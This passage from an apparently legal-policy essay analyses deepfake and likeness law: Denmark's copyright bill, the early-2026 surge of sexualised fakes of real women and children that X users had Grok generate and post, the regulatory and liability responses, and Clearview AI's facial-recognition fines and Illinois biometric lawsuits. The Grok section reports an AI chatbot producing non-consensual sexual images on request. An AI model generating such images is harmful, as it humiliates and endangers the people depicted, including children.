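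A Danish platform that left up a doubtful parody would not risk $25,000 in statutory damages, as it would under the NO FAKES Act. It would therefore have less reason to delete jokes, but also less reason to remove unlawful imitations quickly. The nurse could claim only ordinary damages from the uploader, if she could find him. Performers would be slightly better off, because the draft extends the Copyright Act's compensation rules to section 65a, which covers them, but not to section 73a.

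### Why a face ended up in copyright law

Copyright protects original works, and a person's face is not one. When a photographer takes a portrait, the photographer owns the copyright, not the sitter. Karttunen reports that the Danish authorities acknowledge in their notes to the draft that they do not mean to give citizens a new copyright. They present section 73a as a supplement to unwritten principles that Danish courts apply to pictures of people. In the *Buster Larsen* judgment of 1965, for example, the Supreme Court confirmed that nobody may use a person's picture commercially without permission.

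The ministry chose the Copyright Act for practical reasons. The rule for everyone closely resembles the rule for performers, and the act already governs many of the photographs and recordings that people use to make fakes. But the DSA does not require this choice. A notice under Article 16 works the same way whichever national statute makes the content illegal, so a short law on personality rights would have helped the nurse just as much. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, proposed a general personality right in *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026).

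Hugenholtz thinks the choice does real harm. He argues that intellectual property law exists to turn things into tradeable goods, so a licensable right over one's likeness would encourage deepfakes. He imagines technology companies acquiring the rights of ordinary people and later selling imitations of the dead to their families. This objection applies much more to a Dutch bill, which would give everyone a licensable right over their likeness lasting until 70 years after death, than to section 73a. It has some force against section 65a, but performers already earn their living by licensing their work. In an earlier Wolters Kluwer post, *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, Hugenholtz accepted that it makes sense to give performers control over digital replicas of their performances.

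### The Commission's comments and the missed start dates

EU countries must notify the Commission of planned rules for online services. On 3 February 2026, the Commission responded to Denmark's notification with comments, which Denmark must take into account as far as possible but which do not block the law. The Commission invited the Danish authorities to protect personal characteristics by means other than copyright legislation. It also objected that the performers' right would last until 50 years after death, whereas EU law ends performers' protection 50 years after the performance.

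Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large content-sharing platforms responsible for keeping unlicensed material off their services. According to COMMUNIA, the Commission also feared that, under this rule, section 65a would in effect oblige those platforms to filter for realistic imitations of performances. A singer would then have a kind of automatic protection that the nurse would lack.

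The bill's most serious flaw is that labelling an imitation could remove the imitated person's protection. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. But the Danish ministry wrote in its notes that a clearly labelled imitation will not normally cause confusion, and section 73a does not apply without confusion. Whoever made the nurse's video could add a clear label and leave her with no claim under the new rule. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* reports the Commission's view that a label should not affect whether the law protects the person. Adopting that view would close the gap, but it would also bring a rule against deception closer to a rule against imitation itself, and satirists who label their work would lose an easy way to stay within the law.

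The consultation draft of July 2025 had a start date of 31 March 2026, and the version sent to the Commission had 1 July 2026, but Denmark missed both. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, whose Social Liberal party had backed the 2025 agreement from outside the government, presented the bill to parliament on 8 October 2026. She hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported the same day that the bill kept the limit on satire. It is unclear from press coverage whether she changed the draft to meet the Commission's points on labels and on the performers' term. No confirmed report of a vote in parliament had appeared by early December, although *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) already referred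 to a "new deepfake regime".

### How much the right would add

Hugenholtz doubts that the average citizen has much to gain from the bill. An estimated 90% of deepfakes are pornographic, he writes, and the Danish Criminal Code already punishes sharing manipulated sexual images with up to six months in prison. In an earlier post he cited a 2022 study for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, which found that existing Dutch law was sufficient but hard to enforce against anonymous people in unknown places. But Karttunen reports that Danish lawyers have supported the bill's goal of giving victims more legal certainty. The IPKat's *Deepfakes*, a guest post on an intellectual property blog, describes existing protection around the world as uncertain and uneven, and says the Danish bill aims to provide a defined and predictable legal basis.

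Hugenholtz is probably right about courts, since a judge has time to work out which of half a dozen Danish rules a video breaks. A platform's reviewer doesn't have that time, which is reason enough to have a plain rule. The gain is modest, and it depends on the reviewer being able to see at a glance that the rule applies.

Most claims for damages fail because the people who make fakes are anonymous, but anonymity is less of a problem for notices, which go to the platform. The number of copies is a greater difficulty. Stampe told the Danish news agency Ritzau that Karsten Hønge, a politician from the Socialist People's Party, had been misused in hundreds of false posts about Greenland. A notice under Article 16 identifies particular posts, so somebody would have to find and report them all. The NO FAKES Act would at least require sites built on user uploads to remove later copies with the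 same digital fingerprint.

Satire will be the hardest thing to judge quickly. The ministry's list of protected interests includes reputation, which good satire often damages, so much depends on what "misinformation" means. Justitia, a Danish civil liberties think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define the word, and in October 2025 the parliament's culture committee put that objection to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del, Spørgsmål 29* (2025). A year later Stampe conceded that the line would be difficult to draw and said the courts would have to draw it. But platforms will decide first, and the courts will hear only the few cases that somebody pursues.

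Stampe's own experience shows how awkward the cases will be. Somebody turned a photograph from the minister's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told Ritzau that such a clip may be labelled satire at the end or appear on a satirical page, but that seeing her face and body manipulated still felt like a violation. Under the ministry's notes, a clear label or an obviously satirical setting would count in the maker's favour, so Stampe might well lose a complaint under the bill.

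The last limit, which the ministry conceded in 2025, is that the rules would apply only in Denmark. A large platform could comply by blocking the nurse's video for users in Denmark, and a colleague who commutes from Malmö could still watch it at home in Sweden. Karttunen reports that ministers from every EU country except Hungary signed a declaration, agreed under Denmark's presidency of the EU Council, that citizens must have protection against digital replicas made without consent. Karttunen also reports that Ireland intends to follow the Danish rules. However, several member states told the presidency that the problem goes beyond copyright law, and Karttunen suggests that the EU may need a new category of illegal content that applies in every member state. A notice like the nurse's would then have the same effect in Sweden as in Denmark.

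## The sexualised images made with Grok

A notice like the Copenhagen nurse's deals with one video that somebody has already posted. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X, Elon Musk's social network, made sexualised fakes of real women and children much faster than anyone could have reported them. They used Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, through its account on X. A user would pick a photograph and ask Grok in a few words to undress the person in it, and the account would post the result publicly.

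AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people presented as women. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, or more than 200,000 a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. These totals are estimates. "Sexualised" covers much more than nudity, but several of the laws that people hoped would help are limited to nudity and sexual acts.

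Each picture involved a user who requested it, a company whose model generated it, and a platform that published it, and Musk controls both the company and the platform.

### How long each response took

X first blamed the users. At the start of January, its Safety account warned people who prompted Grok for illegal content, according to the BBC article *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026). Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

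On 14 January X restricted Grok's image tool. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* says the change would limit Grok's ability to make some sexualised images. California's governor and attorney general demanded answers from xAI the same day, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

The timing suggests that governments prompted X to act, though it doesn't show which ones did. Reuters (2026) reported that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had temporarily banned Grok. Malaysia restored access after X added safety measures, and the Philippines agreed to do so after Grok's developer promised to remove the image-manipulation tools. Losing a national market within days is probably a stronger threat than a possible fine in a year or two.

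The table counts days from 25 December, when the AI Forensics sample begins.

| Response | Date | Days | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom opens an investigation of X | 12 January | 18 | Open, with no provisional finding |
| X restricts Grok's image tool | 14 January | 20 | Sexualised fakes still on the service in June |
| European Commission opens an investigation of X | 26 January | 32 | Open, with no decision |
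| UK offence of creating intimate fakes takes effect | 6 February | 43 | In force |
| US platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours | 19 May | 145 | In force |
| Jess Asato, a British MP, sues xAI | June | More than 150 | Pending when last reported, in October |
| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate fakes takes effect | 2 December | 342 | In force |

X's restriction was the only response that changed what Grok would do while the surge was still recent, but it was incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service.

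### Two investigations without a decision

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content before they significantly change a service, take proportionate steps to keep people from seeing it, and remove it quickly once they know of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Ofcom must first gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. Its researchers spent part of February and March auditing X and Grok with their own test accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert.

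In October Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about children's access to pornography, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains why. Investigators had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, but X fixed the fault when they raised it, and it had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom has recorded no other correction in this case.

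The Act also covers only part of what Grok does. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Act regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and publishers of pornography. The duties on illegal content apply to X if a man has the Grok account post a fake of a colleague there, but they do not apply to xAI if he makes the fake in a private chat with Grok and emails it to her manager. Two other British measures cover some of this gap. The data protection regulator is investigating both companies' handling of personal data, and since 6 February it has been a crime to create such an image or ask for one.

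The European Commission is investigating X under the DSA, the law that the nurse would rely on. The DSA also requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports and that none mentioned Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million late that year.

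Vergnolle asks what the DSA can achieve against disinformation or addictive design if regulators cannot enforce it over child abuse images, whose illegality is hardly ever in doubt. The worry is reasonable, but the comparison isn't exact, because the Commission has to prove that X's assessment and precautions were inadequate, not that an image was illegal. That takes longer and gives the company more to argue about, but a duty to manage risk also covers harms that no victim reports.

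### Removal, marking and prohibition

The US Take It Down Act, adopted in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms built on user content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. That person must locate the image and state in good faith that they did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise a platform that fails to comply, but the Act gives the person depicted no right to sue.

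The fixed deadline is an improvement on the DSA, but the duty began four months after the surge, and it would have helped only a little had it applied in January. At 200,000 images a day, users would have made another 400,000 before the first deadline expired, and each woman would have had to find the images of herself. The Act also counts an image as intimate only if it shows, essentially, exposed genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, or sexual conduct. It would not cover a picture of a woman in a transparent bikini that still hid these, however humiliating she found it.

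Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency rules for synthetic content of every kind. Besides the disclosure duty on people who publish deepfakes, it requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks to their output so that software can detect it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August as the start date, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

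Marking images as AI-generated does little for the people in Grok's sexualised pictures. Grok's own account posted them, so everyone could see where they came from, and the people shown were humiliated anyway. A mark can help later, when someone copies a picture to another site and a moderator wants to trace it. The rule is better suited to fakes that do harm by deceiving people, such as a fake of a politician.

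The EU has therefore gone further. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to the outrage over Grok. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate, without explicit consent, realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material, and both have applied since 2 December. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

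The ban covers an app whose purpose is to undress people unless it can reliably show that the person depicted consented. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that a general system such as Grok is covered only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The amendment's preamble lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This is close to a negligence standard, except that a public authority applies it and can act without an injured person bringing the case.

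In early January, Grok would probably have failed that test for nude images. It might have passed for many of the other images, because the preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. British criminal law is broader, since it can treat breasts or buttocks as exposed when only underwear covers them. The EU rule sensibly does not cover swimwear and clothes try-on apps, but it also does not cover much of what frightened women off X.

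When an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the Commission looks first at the risk assessment that the platform makes under the DSA, but X's assessment never mentioned Grok. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate on its own initiative. Any fines it imposes will go to the EU budget, and women who want compensation must rely on national law.

### Whom a victim can sue

The user is the obvious defendant. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, consider suing users close to useless, because they are very hard to identify and usually judgment-proof. This is a little too pessimistic for Grok on X, where the request often appeared publicly beside the image and X held the account details. A victim's lawyer could ask a court to order X to disclose them. The user might still be a teenager with no money, or somebody in another country.

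Even when the user is identified, American torts fit these images badly. Peng and Lee (2025) review them in *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms*. Defamation and false light, a privacy tort against offensive misrepresentation, generally require that a reasonable viewer would take the picture as fact, and some states do not recognise false light. An image posted under the prompt that produced it is plainly fake, so the user's openness becomes a defence. Publicity rights often cover only commercial uses. Intentional infliction of emotional distress does not depend on falsehood, but it requires extreme and outrageous conduct, and courts have rarely extended it to online harms. One of the few successful claims that Peng and Lee mention concerned officials who circulated photographs of a dead teenager.

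Civil liability can avoid this difficulty. China's Civil Code, which Peng and Lee offer as a comparison, prohibits the manipulated use of someone's likeness without requiring the claimant to prove that viewers were deceived or that the maker meant harm.

An American claimant who sues the platform has to overcome Section 230. Under the statute, no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a man makes a nude fake on his own computer and uploads it, Section 230 protects X from most tort claims over the post. But anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information also counts as its provider. Grok generated the sexualised images, so xAI looks at least partly responsible for them.

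xAI could reply that Grok is a tool like any photo editor, and that the user chose the photograph and decided what to do to it. The best-known test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required people looking for a flatmate to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, and the court refused to protect it for that. It did protect the site for whatever users wrote in an open comment box. Grok's prompt field resembles the comment box. But what makes the picture unlawful is the naked body, which was not in the photograph and which the user did not draw. xAI has the weaker side of this argument.

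X might have a stronger Section 230 defence than xAI. If a court treated them as separate companies, X could argue that xAI provided the image and that X merely hosted it. Vergnolle addressed the same problem under the DSA and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have included it in its risk reports. An American judge applying Section 230 would not have to agree.

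Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would apply the ordinary law of design defects to companies that develop generative AI. They write that these companies fall outside Section 230, which is the better reading of the statute, though not the only possible one. A product that lets anyone make sexually explicit fakes of identifiable people easily, anonymously and untraceably would be defective, and the company could avoid liability by building in safeguards. They argue that the developers take the profits and are best placed to limit the harm. They also expect safeguards against sexual fakes to make political fakes harder to produce, even though free-speech law might rule out liability for the political ones.

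The Grok episode is useful evidence for such a case. Courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, and X introduced one on 14 January. Under American rules of evidence, a claimant cannot use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, but she can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that. Vergnolle cites an amended complaint against xAI that already alleges the company left out "industry-standard guardrails".

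The larger obstacle is that American product liability developed around physical injury and property damage, and a woman whom strangers have digitally undressed has usually suffered neither. Courts would have to accept humiliation and distress as the injury. They would also have to accept a claimant who never used the product, and decide whether the user's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between the design and the harm.

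Shavell's problem of defendants who escape suit also applies here. Suppose the images showed 300,000 different people, one in a thousand sued xAI, and each of them won $50,000. xAI would pay $15 million, or $50 for each person pictured. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose that courts could also strip the company of its profits, which would help where a victim's loss is hard to quantify. It would help less if too few people sued, or if the company benefited from the feature more through attention than through sales.

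A case in Britain, where Section 230 does not apply, is testing the toolmaker's liability. Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, publicly criticised Musk and Grok, and users then prompted Grok to make manipulated images of her. The material includes a video that she says showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. In June she sued xAI in the High Court for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, asking for damages and an acknowledgement that the company had acted unlawfully. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that she then asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her. *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported in October that she also wants xAI to delete the existing ones.

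Data protection suits Asato's case better than any of the American torts, because she objects to how xAI processed pictures of her, and that claim doesn't depend on anyone believing the video is real. An order that covered only Asato would work like a property rule for one person, and people could still use Grok to undress everyone else in pictures. It might also require xAI to recognise her face in every picture that users upload. A safeguard that blocked requests to undress anyone would be simpler, and a judge who ordered it would be doing much of a regulator's work.

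American legislators have been trying to repair tort law piece by piece. In *Deepfake Torts*, Kadri and West surveyed proposed and enacted deepfake laws in all 50 states in 2025, before the Grok surge. They found criminal penalties, civil remedies and mixtures of the two, many of which borrowed from tort law. Legislators were changing who may sue, what state of mind a claimant must prove, how causation works, who is immune and what a successful claimant receives. Kadri and West think the amount of change needed is a sign of tort law's limits, since it was not built for anonymous makers, viral copying or harms to society at large. They suggest making companies liable for enabling the creation and spread of fakes, and letting public officials bring civil suits. Suits by public officials would deal with the numbers above better than any change to the torts, because an attorney general can bring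 one case covering 300,000 people.

### The argument for punishing users instead

Ball disagrees with nearly all of this in *The Deepfake Challenge*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He wants states to impose civil or criminal liability on people who spread certain kinds of fakes, such as non-consensual sexual images, and to avoid imposing duties on developers and platforms in advance. He argues that laws that act after the event are easier to enforce because they respond to a demonstrated harm, whereas advance duties may require what is technically impossible, which gives only an illusion of safety, and risk freezing the technology in place. He reports that nearly every deepfake law the states had passed was of the kind he prefers.

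X's warning to its users in early January rested on the same idea, but users kept making the images until X changed the tool. With 3 million pictures, prosecutors could charge only a tiny share of the people responsible, and the rest would know they were unlikely to be charged. The precaution was also technically possible, since X introduced a version of it within three weeks. Requiring a tool to refuse to undress real people is a much narrower demand than stopping deceptive AI content in general, which is what Ball mainly has in mind.

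His objection is stronger when the developer can't control how its model is used. xAI runs Grok on its own computers, so it can refuse a request or ban an account. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can do neither, and people can remove the model's safeguards. The EU's amendment allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. When someone makes a fake at home with a modified open model, the law may be able to act effectively only against the person who made or spread it.

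## Clearview AI, biometric data and the limits of consent

Unlike the women in Grok's pictures, who could see what someone had done to them, most of the people in Clearview AI's database have probably never heard of the company. Clearview, based in New York, copies photographs of faces from public websites, including social media. Its software converts each face into a facial vector, a set of numbers that describes the face's geometry. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

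The links in Clearview's search results can reveal more than the faces do, including a person's name, relationships, politics and religion, as Hamilton (2026) notes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago. Clearview once also sold to private companies, but it now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that one federal agency was already using Clearview before it published a procurement notice for six accounts to help find missing people. The trial judge in the Chicago case credited the database with solving crimes and clearing people wrongly accused, but worried about excessive surveillance and racial inequity.

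Each person in the database becomes easier for a stranger with her photograph to identify, a small loss that is hard to price. Clearview could hardly have asked everyone for consent first, because it usually had a picture but no contact details and would have had to identify people to ask them.

### European fines and an American company

The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing biometric data, meaning bodily measurements that identify someone, unless the person explicitly consents or a narrow exception applies. Five European regulators have fined Clearview.

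| Country | Date | Sum | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data, appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Enforcement notice, still in dispute |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis, delete the data |
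| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for failing to show that it had complied |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders, with further penalties for non-compliance |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, published summaries of the EU decisions. The Italian regulator found that Clearview held biometric and location data unlawfully, and rejected the company's commercial interest as a justification (EDPB, *Facial recognition*, 2022). The Greek case began with one person who was dissatisfied with how Clearview had handled a request to see their data (EDPB, *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022). France gave the company two months to obey and received no proof that it had (EDPB, *Facial recognition*, 2023). The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had ignored two requests for access and had no legal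 basis for holding the data (EDPB, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*).

The EU penalties total €95.7 million, close to half of Clearview's value in January 2024, which the estimate used in the Chicago case put at $225 million. If the company had to pay, this would be a serious deterrent. But noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, says that Clearview has neither challenged nor obeyed the EU authorities' decisions. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reported that the French and Greek regulators had failed to make Clearview pay.

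Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it has no office or customers in the EU and so is not subject to the GDPR (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’*, 2024). It is probably wrong about the law, but it has no assets in Europe to seize, and American courts do not usually collect other countries' fines. Shavell's worry about injurers who escape suit mostly concerned harms that nobody can trace, whereas regulators easily traced this harm to Clearview but still cannot enforce penalties against the company.

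European authorities may have more success against Clearview's managers, who might want to visit Europe. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold them personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, remarked that countries already run cross-border criminal cases over stolen bicycles.

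### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Clearview contested the British fine, so British judges had to decide whether European-style privacy law covers a company that neither photographs people nor sells anything in Britain. In October 2023 a first-instance tribunal ruled that it did not. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), Clearview's customers were all foreign police and security agencies or their contractors, and the tribunal thought that this kind of activity fell outside the GDPR and its British version.

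The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, appealed, and largely won on 6 October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), three Upper Tribunal judges held that the exclusion covers activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves. It does not extend to a private company merely because its customers perform state functions.

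The judges also had to decide whether Clearview's work relates to "monitoring" the behaviour of people in Britain, since the law covers foreign companies on that ground. They read the word broadly, so that a company can monitor people by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for someone to profile them later, even if no person watches them. The law also covers a company that doesn't monitor anyone itself if its data processing relates to monitoring by its customers. On this reading, British law applies to Clearview when a police officer in Ohio uses its service to search for a Londoner's face.

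The ruling settled only whether the ICO had the power to act. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the enforcement notice were justified, and then gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grounds: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, argued that Clearview must lose if it does its own monitoring, since it claims no immunity for its own activities. No report of a judgment had appeared by early December.

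The £7.5 million fine may matter less than an order to delete data, which Clearview argues could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Photographs don't usually come with their subjects' addresses, so a company told to delete the data of everyone in Britain would struggle to work out whose data to delete. But the ICO would face the same obstacle as the Dutch and French regulators in enforcing such an order. More than four years after the fine, no tribunal has yet ruled on whether Clearview broke the law.

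### An Illinois law that pays for each violation

Illinois relies on the people affected to enforce its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a private company that wants to collect any of these must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and must obtain a written release, which makes this a property rule.

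The next subsection is stricter, forbidding a company that holds the data to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it even if the person agrees. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this resembles a rule of inalienability, except that it binds the company holding the data rather than the person it came from. The Illinois legislature evidently thought that signed consent should allow an employer to scan a fingerprint without also allowing a trade in fingerprints.

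A person can sue a company that violates her rights for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or for her actual loss if that is greater. She can also recover her legal fees and ask for an injunction, according to the text on FindLaw. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass without the required notice and release. The National Law Review noted that there was no evidence anyone had misused the print, but the Illinois Supreme Court held that he could sue because the company had invaded his legal right.

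*Rosenbach* makes even harmless violations worth a lawsuit, because a lawyer will represent 100,000 people who are each owed $1,000. Facebook settled an Illinois claim over face scanning for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million.

The same feature can produce absurd sums. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a restaurant manager sued over the fingerprint scans that the chain required of its staff. The Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 that the chain committed a new violation each time it scanned or transmitted a print. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. That is about $1.8 million each. When White Castle asked the court to reconsider, the majority replied that damages were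 discretionary and that worries about excessive awards were for the legislature to address, Claims Journal (2023) reported.

In 2024 the legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly takes the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits only one violation. White Castle's maximum liability for collecting the prints would fall to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the change also applies to cases that were pending when it passed. The ruling is likely to limit damages, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

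The amendment was sensible, because complying takes little more than a form and damages of $1,000 a person still give a company good reason to provide one. The form may not give workers much, though. The Illinois act accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment, so an employer can make a cook who objects to the scanner choose between signing and looking for another job.

### A settlement in shares

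Clearview never gave anyone a consent form. After *The New York Times* exposed its business in January 2020, people sued it across the country, and the courts combined eleven of the cases in Chicago. The Illinois claims were by far the strongest. If the database held only a million Illinois residents, Clearview would owe them $1 billion at $1,000 each, more than four times its estimated value. The retired judge who mediated the settlement talks attested that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions.

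In 2023 Clearview and the plaintiffs agreed to a settlement in which everyone in the United States with a face in the database would share the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. They would be paid if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. If none of these happened, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court's final approval in March 2025. Illinois residents would each get ten shares of the settlement, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

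The payments might have been tiny. If 5 million people from Illinois, 30 million from the other three states and 65 million from elsewhere had all claimed, each share would have been worth about 20 cents before legal fees, giving an Illinois resident about $2 and a Texan about 20 cents. Far fewer people usually claim, so those who did would have received more.

None of the eight original class representatives accepted the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did. A coalition of state attorneys general objected that the settlement didn't stop Clearview from using anyone's face. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), they said it should at least have let all class members opt out. Two class members appealed, arguing among other things that the settlement tied people's compensation to the growth of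 the business that had wronged them.

The appeals court set the settlement aside on 13 July 2026 for the narrower reason that everyone who had agreed to the 10–5–1 split belonged to one of the favoured states, and nobody had negotiated for the people who would get a single share. Hamilton saw nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or with the lack of an injunction, because the likely alternative was a trial that would bankrupt Clearview and leave the class with a small fraction of what it claimed. The case went back to the trial court, where the parties may agree to a similar settlement with better representation.

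The objectors have a point about incentives. If the deal had stood, every extra $1 million in Clearview's value would have been worth $230,000 to the people whose faces it copied. But the founders would have given up almost a quarter of the company, a real penalty for a start-up with little cash. A fine or a judgment could not have taken much more without closing the company, an outcome some of the objectors would no doubt have preferred.

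Another Illinois case, which was not about money, changed Clearview's conduct more. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under the same act and settled in May 2022. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric* reports that the settlement bars Clearview from giving most businesses and other private parties access to its database anywhere in the country. Illinois residents also gained a way to opt out, which the company has since extended to some other states where new privacy laws required it. But to opt out, a person has to know that Clearview exists and presumably has to send it a photo of herself so that it can find the others.

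### Countries where a claimant must show damage

A woman in Manchester with a photograph in the same database would have a much weaker claim than a woman in Chicago. Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, sued Google for secretly tracking more than 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales in 2011 and 2012. He wanted the same sum for each user, and at the £750 he suggested, Google would have owed about £3 billion.

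In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim for £750 per user. The Data Protection Act 1998 compensated people for damage caused by a breach, and the court held that the breach was not itself damage. This was almost the opposite of *Rosenbach*, which allowed people to sue over a breach alone. Each user would have had to prove financial loss or distress, which would probably have cost more than £750, so in practice nobody could go ahead.

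*Lloyd* concerned the old act, but the GDPR is similar. Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage". In a 2023 case against Austria's postal company, which had inferred from statistics that a man probably favoured a far-right party, the EU's highest court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. It also held that the damage need not reach any particular level of seriousness.

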